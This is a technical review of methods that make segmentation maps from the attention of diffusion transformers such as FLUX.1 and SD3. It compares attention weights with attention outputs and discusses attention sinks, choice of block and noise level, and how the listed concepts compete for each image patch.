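*Seg4Diff* (2025), a study of segmentation with MM-DiTs, reports some evidence of this in SD3. In blocks 7 and 8, certain heads have especially long value vectors for image patches, and these heads also gave some of the best segmentation results. However, this is a correlation in a different model, and the segmentation scores came from attention weights, not outputs. A direct test on FLUX.1 would be to scale every head's outputs to the same length before summing the dot products and check whether the map gets worse.

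*Seg4Diff* also shows that heads attend to different parts of an object. For the word "bear", separate heads in block 9 of SD3 attended to parts such as the ears and the legs, and their average covered the whole animal. Averaging over heads can therefore fill in some of the parts that each head misses. The four-patch example has only one head, so it probably makes weight maps look worse than they are.

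Work on an older generator gives a more general reason to expect values to carry information that weights lack. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) divided each cross-attention head of Stable Diffusion 2.1 into a query-key part, which determines how much each image position draws on each word, and an output-value part, which determines what the word adds to the image. They split the output-value matrices into simpler components and found those that responded most to a concept, such as the style of Van Gogh. For the concept of nudity, removing the top 15 to 20% of these components produced clothed figures or empty scenes and left other visual attributes in place.

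A map made from attention weights uses only the query-key part of attention. Experiments by Bae and colleagues show that the value part contains information about particular concepts and that the generator uses it, but they do not show that it helps locate anything. In the model they studied, the values come from the words, whereas in ConceptAttention the useful values seem to come from the image.

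### Position in the grid

Before FLUX.1 multiplies queries by keys, it rotates both according to their positions. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0), their dot product before rotation is 1. If the difference in their positions puts an angle of 60 degrees between them, the dot product falls to 0.5, although their content is the same. Attention weights therefore depend on where a patch is as well as what it contains. FLUX.1 does not rotate the values, so v_i · v_j is not affected in this way.

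This could give outputs an advantage, but the argument has not yet been tested. The output score still depends on the weights a_i and b_j, and position affects both. Value vectors can also contain positional information from the patch representations. In SD3, *Seg4Diff* found a strong positional pattern in the queries, keys and values of most blocks, and a clear grouping by meaning in block 9. A researcher could test the idea on FLUX.1 by recomputing the weight maps from unrotated queries and keys.

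### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever it contains. Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. If a patch of the image is a sink, it can appear bright on the map for any word.

FLUX.1 has attention sinks. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention each position received in FLUX.1-dev, a sibling of FLUX.1-schnell. The most common sink was text position 7, which received the most attention in 13% of the attention heads. The last text position, next to the image, received the most in 6%. The patch in the bottom-left corner of the image received the most in 3% and was among the top five in 18%.

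Concept tokens cannot attend to the prompt, so the two text positions cannot affect them directly, but the corner patch can. If a concept gives the corner patch a weight of 0.4, the weight map has a bright corner that has nothing to do with the concept. The effect on the output map depends on the length of the corner's value vector. A short vector adds little to the concept's output, while a long one pulls that output towards the content of the corner and distorts the whole map.

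Li and colleagues tested two interventions on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. They either penalised the raw scores of the sink positions, which sends the attention elsewhere, or kept the attention weights and replaced the sinks' value vectors with zeros. The penalty lowered an average of four measures of image quality and prompt matching by 0.19%, and zeroing the values lowered it by 0.71%. Li and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the values contain useful information. But the drop may also be larger because zeroing shortens the output vector. A sink with a weight of 0.4, for example, then contributes nothing, and no other token takes over its share.

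Sinks are probably a minor factor in concept maps on FLUX.1. They dominate only about 3 to 5% of heads, and the strongest are in layers 39 to 47, far beyond the 19 dual-stream blocks. The softmax over concepts also removes a bright corner if all the listed words share it. This may partly explain why the softmax raised the weight map's mAP by 14 points and the output map's by only 2, but other shared effects, such as position, would produce the same pattern.

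A position can receive a lot of attention without much affecting how well the picture matches the prompt. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the position that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer, at each step of generation in SD3. That position received 9.5% of the layer's attention on average. Over 553 prompts, blocking it changed CLIP-T, a standard measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, by only −0.0005, which was within the margin of error. The pictures did look different, and the change was about six times as large as when Wu and Summa blocked the same number of random positions.

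A token can receive a lot of attention and still matter little to whether the picture fits the prompt. This is a reason to be careful with any map that treats attention weights as importance. However, this mismatch does not explain the results on ImageNet-Segmentation, because most of the attention sinks in SD3 were text positions, which do not appear on a map of the image.

### The direction of the weights

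The weight map in the comparison shows the attention from the concept to each image patch. A map could also show the attention from each patch to the word. The weights differ between the two directions because the first multiplies a text query by an image key, while the second multiplies an image query by a text key.

Softmax also divides attention differently in each direction. From text to image, all the patches share the concept's total of 1. If the dog's head gets 0.7, at most 0.3 is left for everything else, however well the body matches. From image to text, each patch has its own total of 1, so the weight on "dog" could be 0.6 for the head and 0.5 for the body. Image-to-text attention should therefore make it easier to cover a whole object.

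*Seg4Diff* found that image-to-text maps in SD3 had fuller and more connected shapes than text-to-image maps, which often covered only part of the object or covered it faintly. The paper suggests this is because image-to-text attention directly updates the patches, which become the picture. It describes the evidence as consistent across prompts but not a formal proof. The comparison is visual, and the paper gives no mIoU for the text-to-image direction.

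*Seg4Diff* found that patches in SD3 also attend more to text tokens than to image patches, even though the image-to-text part of the attention table is about 40 times smaller than the image-to-image part. Text tokens mostly attend to other text tokens.

The FLUX.1 experiment therefore compared the output map with what is probably the weaker kind of weight map. ConceptAttention does not let patches attend to concept tokens, so image-to-text weights for the concepts do not exist in a normal run. One could still compute them separately from the patch queries and concept keys, without changing the image. Helbling and colleagues do not report such a map, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point gap would remain. The gap also varies between models. On SD3, Zhang and Zhang found that output maps beat raw cross-attention maps by less than one point of mIoU.

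## Does the advantage hold on other models and against better attention-weight maps?

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, output maps beat raw cross-attention maps by about as much as they do on FLUX.1, but on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium the advantage almost disappears. Helbling and colleagues describe ConceptAttention in the ICML abstract as working for "popular image models". Zhang and Zhang provide an independent check, because they ran ConceptAttention and two kinds of attention-weight map on both Stable Diffusion models as baselines for AnchorDiff. The two kinds were raw cross-attention maps and maps from Seg4Diff, which selects its attention weights more carefully.

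| Model | Map | ImageNet-Seg. mIoU | ImageNet-Seg. mAP | PascalVOC mIoU | PascalVOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | raw cross-attention | 67.9% | 86.8% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| SD3 | Seg4Diff | 69.7% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| SD3 | ConceptAttention | 68.8% | 85.5% | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| SD3.5 | raw cross-attention | 62.0% | 89.4% | 58.0% | 92.4% |
| SD3.5 | Seg4Diff | 66.0% | 83.3% | 67.9% | 87.4% |
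| SD3.5 | ConceptAttention | 72.0% | 88.5% | 71.6% | 92.2% |

Each PascalVOC photograph in this test contains a single annotated class, so both benchmarks measure how well a map separates one known object from its background.

### Better masks, but not a better ranking

On ImageNet-Segmentation, ConceptAttention beat the raw maps by 0.8 points of mIoU on SD3 and by 10 points on SD3.5. But the raw maps had higher mAP in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.7 points, whereas on FLUX.1 ConceptAttention had led on mAP as well. So in the Stable Diffusion models, the raw weights rank the patches at least as well as the outputs do, and ConceptAttention's mIoU advantage comes from where the threshold falls.

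The results for the raw maps show how much the threshold matters. From SD3 to SD3.5, their mAP on ImageNet-Segmentation rose by almost 3 points while their mIoU fell by 6, so the newer model ranked the patches better but produced worse masks. ConceptAttention gained only 3 points, so its 10-point lead on SD3.5 is due more to the fall in the raw maps' mIoU than to its own improvement.

The softmax over concepts also matters more on SD3 and SD3.5 than on FLUX.1. When Zhang and Zhang removed it, ConceptAttention's mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation dropped to 58.9% on SD3 and 58.7% on SD3.5, below the raw cross-attention maps in both cases. On FLUX.1, the output map still beat the weight map by 15 points when neither used the softmax. Zhang and Zhang do not state whether they applied the same softmax to their raw maps. If they did not, adding it might close some of the gap on SD3.5, since it improved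 the weight map by 10 points on FLUX.1.

ConceptAttention's mIoU and mAP for SD3 on PascalVOC, listed in the table as 72.04 and 88.48, are doubtful because they are identical to its results for SD3.5 on ImageNet-Segmentation. A second table in the paper also gives 72.04 for SD3.5, so the PascalVOC entry is more likely to be the copying error. The 3-point lead in mIoU and the 4-point deficit in mAP on PascalVOC with SD3 are therefore uncertain.

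Small gaps between methods also mean little, because results for the same method can differ widely between implementations. In the February version of the ConceptAttention paper, Helbling and colleagues report an mIoU of 47.6% on ImageNet-Segmentation for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2. Zhang and Zhang report 72.1% for the same method, model and benchmark, which would put word maps from an older U-Net about level with ConceptAttention on SD3.5. This difference of 24 points is larger than any gap between methods in the table above, so it is safer to compare rows within one study than across studies.

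### How Seg4Diff reads attention weights

A raw cross-attention map may be poor because attention weights are a poor signal or because the map uses the wrong weights. *Seg4Diff* tested the second possibility by looking for the blocks where attention best matches image patches to the words that describe them, which it calls "semantic grounding experts". In SD3, block 9's attention weights gave the best segmentation of any block, and the value vectors of its text tokens were unusually long compared with those of its image tokens. Block 9 was also the expert in SD3.5, and blocks 12 and 17 showed a similar pattern in FLUX.1-dev.

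To segment a photograph, Seg4Diff uses the names of the classes in it as the prompt, such as "car mountain sky water". It mixes the photograph with noise, runs the generator once, and takes the expert block's attention weights from each patch to each word. It then averages the weights over all attention heads and, if a class name has several tokens, over those tokens too. For example, a patch with weights of 0.10 for "potted" and 0.06 for "plant" scores 0.08 for "potted plant". Each pixel gets the class with the highest score.

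Unlike the raw maps on FLUX.1, Seg4Diff uses one block instead of averaging over many, and it uses the attention from patches to words, which tends to cover objects more fully than the attention from words to patches.

*Seg4Diff* also compared attention weights with the raw query-key scores before softmax. The weights reached 89.0% mIoU on PascalVOC, against 83.2% for the raw scores. Softmax never changes the order of the words for one patch in one head, so the difference must arise when the method averages over heads or tokens.

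Softmax reduces the influence of heads that attend mostly to something other than the words being compared. Suppose one head gives a patch on a dog raw scores of 1 for "dog", 4 for "grass" and 10 for some other token, while a second head gives it 5, 3 and 3. The raw scores average 3 for "dog" and 3.5 for "grass", so the patch gets the wrong label. After softmax, the first head gives almost nothing to either word, because nearly all its attention goes to the other token. The second head gives 0.79 to "dog" and 0.11 to "grass", so the averages are about 0.39 and 0.05, and the patch is labelled correctly.

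Seg4Diff uses ordinary prompt tokens as its concept words, so unlike ConceptAttention, it can't map a new word on a generated picture without changing the picture. This doesn't matter for a photograph, and the prompt may even help, because it gives the model a correct list of the photograph's contents before the model processes the image.

### The same read-out on three models

*Seg4Diff* applied its method to three generators and reported mIoU on five benchmarks. Pascal-Context and ADE20K contain varied scenes with many labelled classes, Cityscapes contains street scenes, and COCO-Object contains everyday objects.

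| Model | PascalVOC | COCO-Object | Pascal-Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 89.2% | 62.0% | 49.0% | 34.2% | 26.5% |
| SD3.5 | 86.1% | 57.8% | 43.4% | 30.7% | 23.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 83.1% | 50.6% | 38.2% | 23.9% | 17.1% |

The PascalVOC scores are high partly because the test is easy. The prompt names only the classes present in the image, and the evaluation leaves out the background. If a dog is the only labeled object in a photograph, every dog pixel gets the right label, however bad the map is. The scene benchmarks are more informative because most of their images contain several of the candidate classes.

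FLUX.1-dev scored lowest on all five benchmarks, 6 to 11 points behind SD3. Attention weights therefore seem to be a weaker signal in FLUX.1 than in SD3, at least with this method. This may be one reason Helbling and colleagues found an 11-point gap on FLUX.1 schnell, while Zhang and Zhang found a gap of less than one point on SD3.

FLUX.1 rotates queries and keys by position, whereas SD3 adds position information to the patches before the first block. This difference could contribute to FLUX.1's weaker weight maps. But rotation can't be the only cause, because SD3.5 handles position the way SD3 does and also scored lower than SD3 on every benchmark.

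### Outputs against the better weight maps

Zhang and Zhang's reruns allow a comparison of Seg4Diff and ConceptAttention on the same models. On SD3, the two were about equal on ImageNet-Segmentation. Seg4Diff had the higher mIoU, 69.7% against 68.8%, and ConceptAttention had the higher mAP. On SD3.5, ConceptAttention led by 6 points of mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation and by 4 on PascalVOC, and it also led on mAP.

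Seg4Diff's choice of attention weights produced better masks than the raw maps but ranked the patches less accurately. It raised mIoU in all four cases, including by 10 points on PascalVOC with SD3.5, and lowered mAP in all four.

Single-object photographs may not be the best test of either method, because users often want to separate several objects in one scene. On Zhang and Zhang's own images of look-alike objects, Seg4Diff separated the objects better than ConceptAttention on both models.

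In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) tested ConceptAttention on FLUX.1 schnell and Seg4Diff on SD3 Medium, the models from the methods' original papers. They used six benchmarks with several classes per image. They focused on a refinement step applied after each method, but also reported results without it. The last benchmark, COCO-Stuff-27, groups objects and surfaces such as grass and walls into 27 broad classes.

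| Benchmark | ConceptAttention mIoU | Seg4Diff mIoU | ConceptAttention mAP | Seg4Diff mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC | 52.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Pascal-Context | 44.6% | 48.4% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| ADE20K | 22.2% | 35.0% | 34.1% | 53.9% |
| Cityscapes | 19.0% | 26.0% | 25.7% | 44.7% |
| COCO-Object | 31.3% | 31.1% | 56.9% | 67.1% |
| COCO-Stuff-27 | 30.8% | 29.4% | 37.4% | 45.8% |

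ConceptAttention led clearly in mIoU only on PascalVOC. Seg4Diff led by up to 13 points on Pascal-Context, ADE20K and Cityscapes, and had higher mAP on all six benchmarks. Attention weights from a suitable model and block can therefore compete with attention outputs in complex scenes.

These results can't show which signal is better, because the generator and the method change together. *Seg4Diff* suggests that the generator matters a lot. Its method scored 11 points lower on Pascal-Context, 10 lower on ADE20K and 9 lower on Cityscapes with FLUX.1-dev than with SD3. Seg4Diff's leads over ConceptAttention on these benchmarks were 4, 13 and 7 points, so the choice of generator could account for the whole lead on Pascal-Context and Cityscapes and most of it on ADE20K. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies and two versions of FLUX.1.

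The methods may also have been given different word lists. On PascalVOC, Chakraborty and colleagues listed the classes in each image and seven background words. On the other benchmarks, they report using every class name for every image, which means 150 names on ADE20K. Yet their scores for Seg4Diff on Pascal-Context, ADE20K and Cityscapes are all within one point of those in the original paper, where the prompt named only the classes in the image. Choosing among 150 names should be much harder, so the close match raises the possibility that Seg4Diff had shorter lists and therefore an easier task. Seg4Diff also uses only 77 text positions on SD3, too few for 150 names in a single prompt, though Chakraborty and colleagues may have split the names over several prompts.

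A controlled comparison would run both methods on FLUX.1 and on SD3 with the same photographs, noise level and word list, and would compare the signals within the same block. Seg4Diff uses its best block while ConceptAttention usually averages over many, so the choice of blocks could explain a difference in their results. Making an output map from block 9 of SD3 would remove this mismatch in blocks. The test should include scenes with several classes as well as single objects, and should report mAP so that a badly placed threshold doesn't decide the result. Zhang and Zhang cover the single-object part of this comparison on SD3 and SD3.5.

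### Following attention for more than one step

There is another way to improve a weight map without using value vectors. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, treat the attention weights as the probabilities of a random walk from token to token. An ordinary weight map shows where the walk could be after one step from the chosen word. Their method continues for several steps, so it also counts the patches that the word reaches through other patches. If b is the row of weights from the word and A is the table of weights between patches, the second step gives

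b₂ = bA

In the earlier example with four patches, "dog" gave 0.7 of its attention to the head and 0.1 to each of the other three patches. Each patch gave 0.45 to itself, 0.45 to the other patch of its kind, and 0.05 to each of the remaining two.

| Patch | One step | Two steps | Three steps | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| body | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
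| grass | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| grass | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

After two steps the body matches the head, as it did in the output map. A share of 0.7 × 0.45 of the walk reaches the body from the head, and the other three patches contribute 0.055. As the walk continues, the contrast with the grass fades until the map no longer depends on the starting word. The useful maps come from intermediate steps, where Erel and colleagues also found sharper segmentation.

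The walk stays on the dog for a while because dog patches mostly attend to each other. Erel and colleagues call such groups "metastable" and use the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention table to measure how slowly a walk settles. In the example this eigenvalue is 0.8, so each step keeps 80% of the remaining imbalance between dog and grass. They found that heads with a higher second-largest eigenvalue were more useful for segmentation, so it can be used to weight heads without any masks.

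Erel and colleagues report state-of-the-art zero-shot segmentation with these tools. Their formulation requires the same tokens to supply both queries and keys, and it covers ordinary self-attention and "hybrid attention blocks". The joint attention of an MM-DiT meets this requirement because words and patches form one sequence. With concept tokens, the walk could start from the concept's weights and continue through the patches without changing the image.

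The random walk would probably need more steps on a real picture than in the example. Zhang and Zhang found that patches in the Stable Diffusion 3 family attend mostly to their neighbours, so the walk would cross a large object slowly and some of it would leak into the background. Output maps can match distant parts of an object in a single step if those parts have similar value vectors. Running the random walk and ConceptAttention on SD3 from the same concept tokens would show whether this difference matters in practice.

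### Newer generators and single-stream blocks

The studies compared here tested FLUX.1, SD3 and SD3.5. They report no concept maps for FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image, an open image generator from Alibaba, so the case for using the method on either model depends on its architecture being similar to those of the tested models.

FLUX.2 would be a harder case than SD3.5, because only the first 8 of its 56 blocks are dual-stream. Helbling and colleagues found that later dual-stream blocks gave better maps on FLUX.1, so 8 early blocks may not be enough. FLUX.2 also replaces T5 with a vision-language model, so a user would have to check that encoding a single word by itself still produces a useful vector.

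The obvious alternative is to continue the concept tokens into the single-stream blocks, with the same one-way attention and a slightly different update.

Such an experiment could also test whether value maps fail because words and patches get their value vectors from different matrices. If that is the reason, value maps should improve in single-stream blocks, where words and patches share one matrix. Weight maps might get worse there, since the strongest attention sinks in FLUX.1-dev are in its single-stream blocks.

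## Which layers and noise levels give the best maps?

The best-supported method on FLUX.1 is to mix the image with noise in roughly equal parts and average the maps from the later dual-stream blocks. Both settings come from Helbling and colleagues, who tested them on ImageNet-Segmentation. Later results mostly support these settings, but also show that neighbouring blocks can differ sharply and that combining several noise levels works better than using one.

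### Later blocks are better, but unevenly

Helbling and colleagues expected deeper blocks to have more refined representations, so they made a separate map from each dual-stream block. Accuracy, mIoU and mAP all improved with depth. Combining all the blocks gave a better map than any one block, but for their main results they averaged only the last ten. These results don't conflict with that choice, because the paper doesn't compare the all-block map with the ten-block average.

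Early blocks may do less harm than their low scores suggest. Suppose a late block gives a dog patch a share of 0.8 for "dog" and a grass patch 0.2, while an early block gives both 0.5. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35, so the contrast is lower, but a threshold at the mean still produces the same mask. Leaving out the early blocks is a precaution against errors that can change the mask, such as a bright strip along the edge of the picture.

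Chakraborty and colleagues made maps from each of blocks 10 to 18 on PascalVOC and found that their quality rose and fell sharply from one block to the next, so using only the last block is risky. These swings are compatible with the earlier trend across blocks 0 to 18, because late blocks can be better than early ones overall even if one late block is much worse than its neighbour.

The swings also suggest that gradual refinement does not fully explain the trend. Much of a vector's content carries over from one block to the next, but each block has its own query, key and value matrices. A sudden drop in quality is more likely to come from those matrices than from patches becoming less refined. Measuring how much the vectors change between a good block and a bad neighbour would help test this.

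Block 18 is the last dual-stream block but only a third of the way through FLUX.1. *Diff-Feat* (2025), which uses diffusion models to label the contents of images, found the best image features in the middle blocks. The best block for attention weights in SD3 was block 9, also well before the end. Map quality on FLUX.1 might therefore peak and then decline somewhere in the single-stream blocks, which the sweep did not cover.

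*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* compared the last ten blocks with the last five on three benchmarks to check whether its correction for long concept lists worked with both ranges, not to find the best range. It kept ten as the default. For the corrected maps, it averages the raw scores before the softmax instead of after, which saves computation.

### A half-noisy image beats a clean one

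Helbling and colleagues found that the best maps came from the "middle to later stages of the noise schedule", which in their numbering means about half noise or somewhat less, even though a clean photograph contains the most information about the object. They chose timestep 500 of 1,000 using ImageNet-Segmentation, so their main scores on that benchmark may be slightly too high.

Timestep numbers aren't always comparable between papers. Helbling and colleagues plot their sweep from pure noise at 0 to a clean image at the other end, while many papers count in the opposite direction. Timestep 500 means the same in both systems, but 900 means almost no noise in theirs and almost pure noise in the other.

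Chakraborty and colleagues ran a check on PascalVOC, using FLUX.1 schnell with four steps. The noise levels in this table are calculated assuming that the steps are evenly spaced and step 0 is pure noise. All runs include the paper's other refinements, so the scores are higher than for ConceptAttention alone.

| Steps used | Noise level | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 54.8% | 75.0% |
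| 2 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 77.3% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53.4% | 72.5% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | all three | 57.4% | 77.7% |

The middle noise level was again the best single choice, and the cleanest of the three was the worst. Some noise also helps when the maps come from attention weights instead of attention outputs. *Seg4Diff* got its best results at timestep 8 of 28 on both PascalVOC and COCO-Object.

### Why some noise might help

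Helbling and colleagues say one reason to add noise is that it makes the image more like the model's training inputs. That could explain why a completely clean image gives worse maps, but not why a half-noisy image should give better maps than a slightly noisy one, because the model also saw slightly noisy images in training.

A more promising explanation is that the noise level changes what the network has to work out. With little noise, nearby pixels are often enough to restore the missing detail, but with more noise, it helps to know that the blurred shape is a dog. *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan, 2026) tested part of this idea by comparing self-attention maps at 14 noise levels with hand-drawn masks of objects and their parts, such as a car and its door. In all six generators, the maps matched whole objects better with more noise and parts better with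 less. This idea can't explain why map quality falls again at high noise, where the noise presumably hides the object.

*Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) derives the rise and the fall from a simplified model of image data. In this model, each class of images has a simple structure, plus variation of size δ that is irrelevant to the class. As the noise level σ grows, denoising removes more of the irrelevant variation, at a rate that depends on σ²/δ². If δ is 0.1, this ratio is 1 at σ = 0.1 and 25 at σ = 0.5. But confidence in the correct class also falls, and beyond some noise level this loss outweighs the benefit of removing the variation. Simple classifiers trained on features from different noise levels showed the same peak.

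However, the peak at intermediate noise does not always appear. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) separates features into a stable signal and leftover variation. The signal was strongest at intermediate noise, while the leftover variation kept growing as noise increased. After long training on limited data, the peak in classification accuracy disappeared, and accuracy fell steadily with more noise. A generator fine-tuned for a long time on a few images might therefore give better maps with less noise.

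Diffusion models don't always settle what is in the picture first, then the shapes and finally the edges, so the middle of generation is not necessarily the best time to look for shapes. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) tested this order by measuring how much denoising improves when the model also receives the image's class, then the object mask, then the edges. Only one of the paper's four types of diffusion model followed the order strictly. Those that did not included models that work on pixels or on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. FLUX.1 uses a similar autoencoder, so it may not follow the order strictly either.

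The evidence for these explanations comes from classifiers, self-attention and denoising errors, not from concept maps. One direct test would be to map "dog" and "ear" at several noise levels. If the explanation based on parts and objects is right, the best level for "ear" should be lower than for "dog".

### Averaging several noise levels

Averaging scores over several noise levels avoids having to choose one. Chakraborty and colleagues averaged ConceptAttention's scores over steps 1, 2 and 3, which raised mIoU on PascalVOC from 52.7% to 54.4% and mAP from 71.1% to 72.1%. The single-step baseline was probably step 2, because the baseline's score with the other refinements matches the score for step 2 in the table. If so, averaging beat the best single level. With the other refinements, the gains from averaging were smaller, at 1.2 points of mIoU and 0.4 of mAP.

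Some of this gain could come from using three samples of random noise rather than three noise levels. Nakhli and colleagues tried one to five noise samples with their own method on Cityscapes, and mIoU stayed between 27.4% and 28.0% with no clear trend. This suggests that extra samples matter little, but running ConceptAttention three times at step 2 would test this directly.

For a photograph, each extra noise level requires another pass through the network. Chakraborty and colleagues measured 0.86 seconds for one pass on an Nvidia A100 and 2.6 seconds for the whole method with three passes. A generated picture needs no extra passes because the sampler runs every step anyway, so the program only has to store more outputs. But the picture is still changing during those steps, so if the dog moves slightly, an average that includes early steps may mark its earlier position as well as its final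 one.

*MMDiff* reports a much larger gain, but it is harder to apply to concept maps. Using the generator's features from four timesteps instead of one raised segmentation mIoU from 50.2% to 78.9%. The single timestep was the clean end of the schedule, which is probably a poor choice, so the comparison doesn't show how much averaging over timesteps would improve on a good middle noise level. The gain also came from the generator's features, which concept maps only supplement in that system. Adding the maps to the single-timestep features raised mIoU to 63.8%.

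### Choosing a level for each position

Nakhli and colleagues choose a noise level separately for each position in the image, because the right level can vary within one picture. In one of their examples, the best timestep was around 500 for one point and around 40 for another (here a higher number means more noise). The method uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older U-Net model, and works without concept words:

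1. Add noise to the image at 22 levels, from timestep 10 to 900, and run the network at each level. Collect the self-attention weights M and the features F from the last block of the encoder.
2. Compute V = MF, which gives each position a weighted average of features, much like an attention output. The cosine similarity between two positions' averages shows how alike they are.
3. For each position, compare its list of similarities at every pair of noise levels. The list usually stays stable over a range of levels and then changes quickly.
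4. Find those changes. The method treats the noise levels as points in a network, linked more strongly if their lists are alike. It gives each level a number so that strongly linked levels have similar numbers, and then looks for jumps.
5. Use the second stable range, counting from the least noise. Combine the similarities from the chosen level with those from lower levels, which preserve detail, and divide the image into regions.

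For a point on a truck's tyre, the lowest range matched the tyres, the next matched the whole truck, and the one after that included other foreground objects. Most positions had three to five ranges. On Cityscapes, the second range gave an mIoU of 27.8%, compared with 25.5% for the first, 25.3% for the third and 12.4% for the fifth. One fixed timestep for the whole image gave 25.6%, so the adaptive choice added 2.2 points.

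That gain takes more time per image. On PascalVOC, the full method took 15.2 seconds per image and reached 57.8% mIoU. With 11 noise levels it took 8.1 seconds and reached 56.1%, and with three it took 3.5 seconds and reached 51.1%. These scores are not comparable with those of concept maps, because the regions have no names and the evaluation matches them to the true classes before scoring.

Nakhli and colleagues also ran the method on two diffusion transformers, PixArt-Alpha and Lumina-Next. The models reached 24.8% and 24.0% on Cityscapes, with settings chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team compared fixed and adaptive timesteps only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it is unknown whether adaptive timesteps help transformers.

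A version for concept maps might work better if the noise level depended on the concept as well as the position. At the same point on a tyre, the map for "wheel" should cover a small region and the map for "truck" a large one, but the method always uses the second range.

### Settings for a first map

For a photograph on FLUX.1 schnell, a reasonable start is to average blocks 9 to 18 at a noise level of 0.5. Running three passes, at levels of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, should give a slightly better map. Generating a picture in four steps already includes these three levels, so using them adds almost no computation, and it is best to leave out the pure-noise step. Adaptive selection is hard to justify for routine use until someone has tested it with concept tokens.

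These block numbers may be wrong for another generator. It is safer to test each block on a small set of photographs with masks, choose a range, and then measure the quality of its maps on different photographs.

Some bad choices of block or noise level are visible in the map itself. The noise level may be too low if the map for "dog" highlights only the ears, and too high if it highlights everything in the foreground. If four concepts each have a share close to 0.25 everywhere, the chosen blocks and noise level barely distinguish them. A map that changes a lot when you switch to a neighbouring block or draw a new noise sample needs more averaging. The cause is harder to identify when objects look hollow, with bright outlines and dark centres. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this mainly to scoring each patch separately, so changing the noise level may not fix it.

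## Why does a map change with the other concepts listed, and spill onto look-alikes?

The map for "dog" can change when a user adds "wolf" to the list, even if the picture stays the same. This context dependence arises because the softmax over concepts divides each patch's weight among the listed words, and because the concept tokens attend to each other, so one word can alter another's attention output. In a related problem, concept leakage, the map for "dog" also highlights a wolf standing next to the dog.

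### Competition for each patch

In the earlier example, a patch scored 3 for "dog", 1 for "grass" and 0 for "sky". Suppose the user adds "wolf", and the same patch scores 2.8 for it.

| Concept | Score | e to that power | Share without "wolf" | Share with "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| wolf | 2.8 | 16.44 | – | 0.41 |
| grass | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| sky | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

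When "wolf" is added, it gets 0.41 of the patch, and every other word's share falls to 59% of what it was. The ratio between "dog" and "grass" stays the same, so within one block a new word can get the largest share of the patch but can't raise "grass" above "dog".

However, adding a concept can change the order of the patches on a single map. Suppose a patch on the dog's leg scores 2 for "dog", 1 for "grass" and 0 for "sky", which gives "dog" a share of 0.67. Adding "wolf", which scores only 0.5 there, lowers that share to 0.58. The first patch was brighter than the leg before the addition (0.84 against 0.67) but is dimmer after it (0.50 against 0.58). A longer list can therefore lower mAP as well as mIoU.

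### Concepts that change each other

Attention among the concept tokens changes the raw scores, while the softmax leaves them as they are. In the earlier example with two patches, the attention weights for the "dog" token were 0.61 on the dog patch and 0.22 on itself. If a new "wolf" token also has a raw score of 1 with the query for "dog", these weights fall to 0.50 and 0.18, and "wolf" gets 0.18. Nearly a fifth of the output for "dog" then comes from the value vector of "wolf". This can change the score for "dog" at every patch, and the altered concept vector then enters the next block. The effect may be smaller in a real picture, where attention is spread over thousands of patches.

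To separate the two causes, a user can run the model with the long list, store the raw scores, and leave "wolf" out only when computing the softmax. Any difference between this map and one from a run without "wolf" in the list comes from attention among the concepts.

Zhang and Zhang did not run this test, but their results for ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation allow a rough estimate of both effects. With only the object's name on the list, mIoU was 54.7% on SD3 and 55.2% on SD3.5, 14 to 17 points below the full method with background words. If the version without the softmax kept the background words as concept tokens, attention among the concepts accounts for 3 to 4 of those points and the softmax for 10 to 13.

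Context dependence is therefore partly a useful property. The other words on the list improve the map if they are well chosen.

### Absent concepts

The softmax always divides a total of 1 among the listed concepts, even when none of them matches the patch. Suppose the list is "dog" and "cat", and a patch of grass scores −1 for "dog" and −2 for "cat". Both words match badly, but "dog" still gets a share of 0.73. In the earlier example, "wolf" got a share of 0.41 on a dog patch, so its map could show a convincing dog-shaped region in a picture with no wolf.

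Common ways of showing and scoring maps hide this problem. If a program stretches each map to the full range of colours, even a faint map looks strong. Thresholding at the mean also produces a mask for any word, whether or not the image shows what it names, because some patches lie above the mean unless the map is uniform.

The single-object tests by Helbling and colleagues score only the map for a class known to be in the image, so they do not penalise such masks.

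The raw dot products keep some information about how well a word matches. But they also depend on the lengths of the output vectors, so a cutoff for deciding that an object is present would need testing on pictures with and without the object.

### Why the lists include "grass" and "sky"

The list includes words such as "grass" and "sky" so that the softmax can compare the object with other concepts. If the list had only one word, the map would be uniform. These added words work best when they match the image's background.

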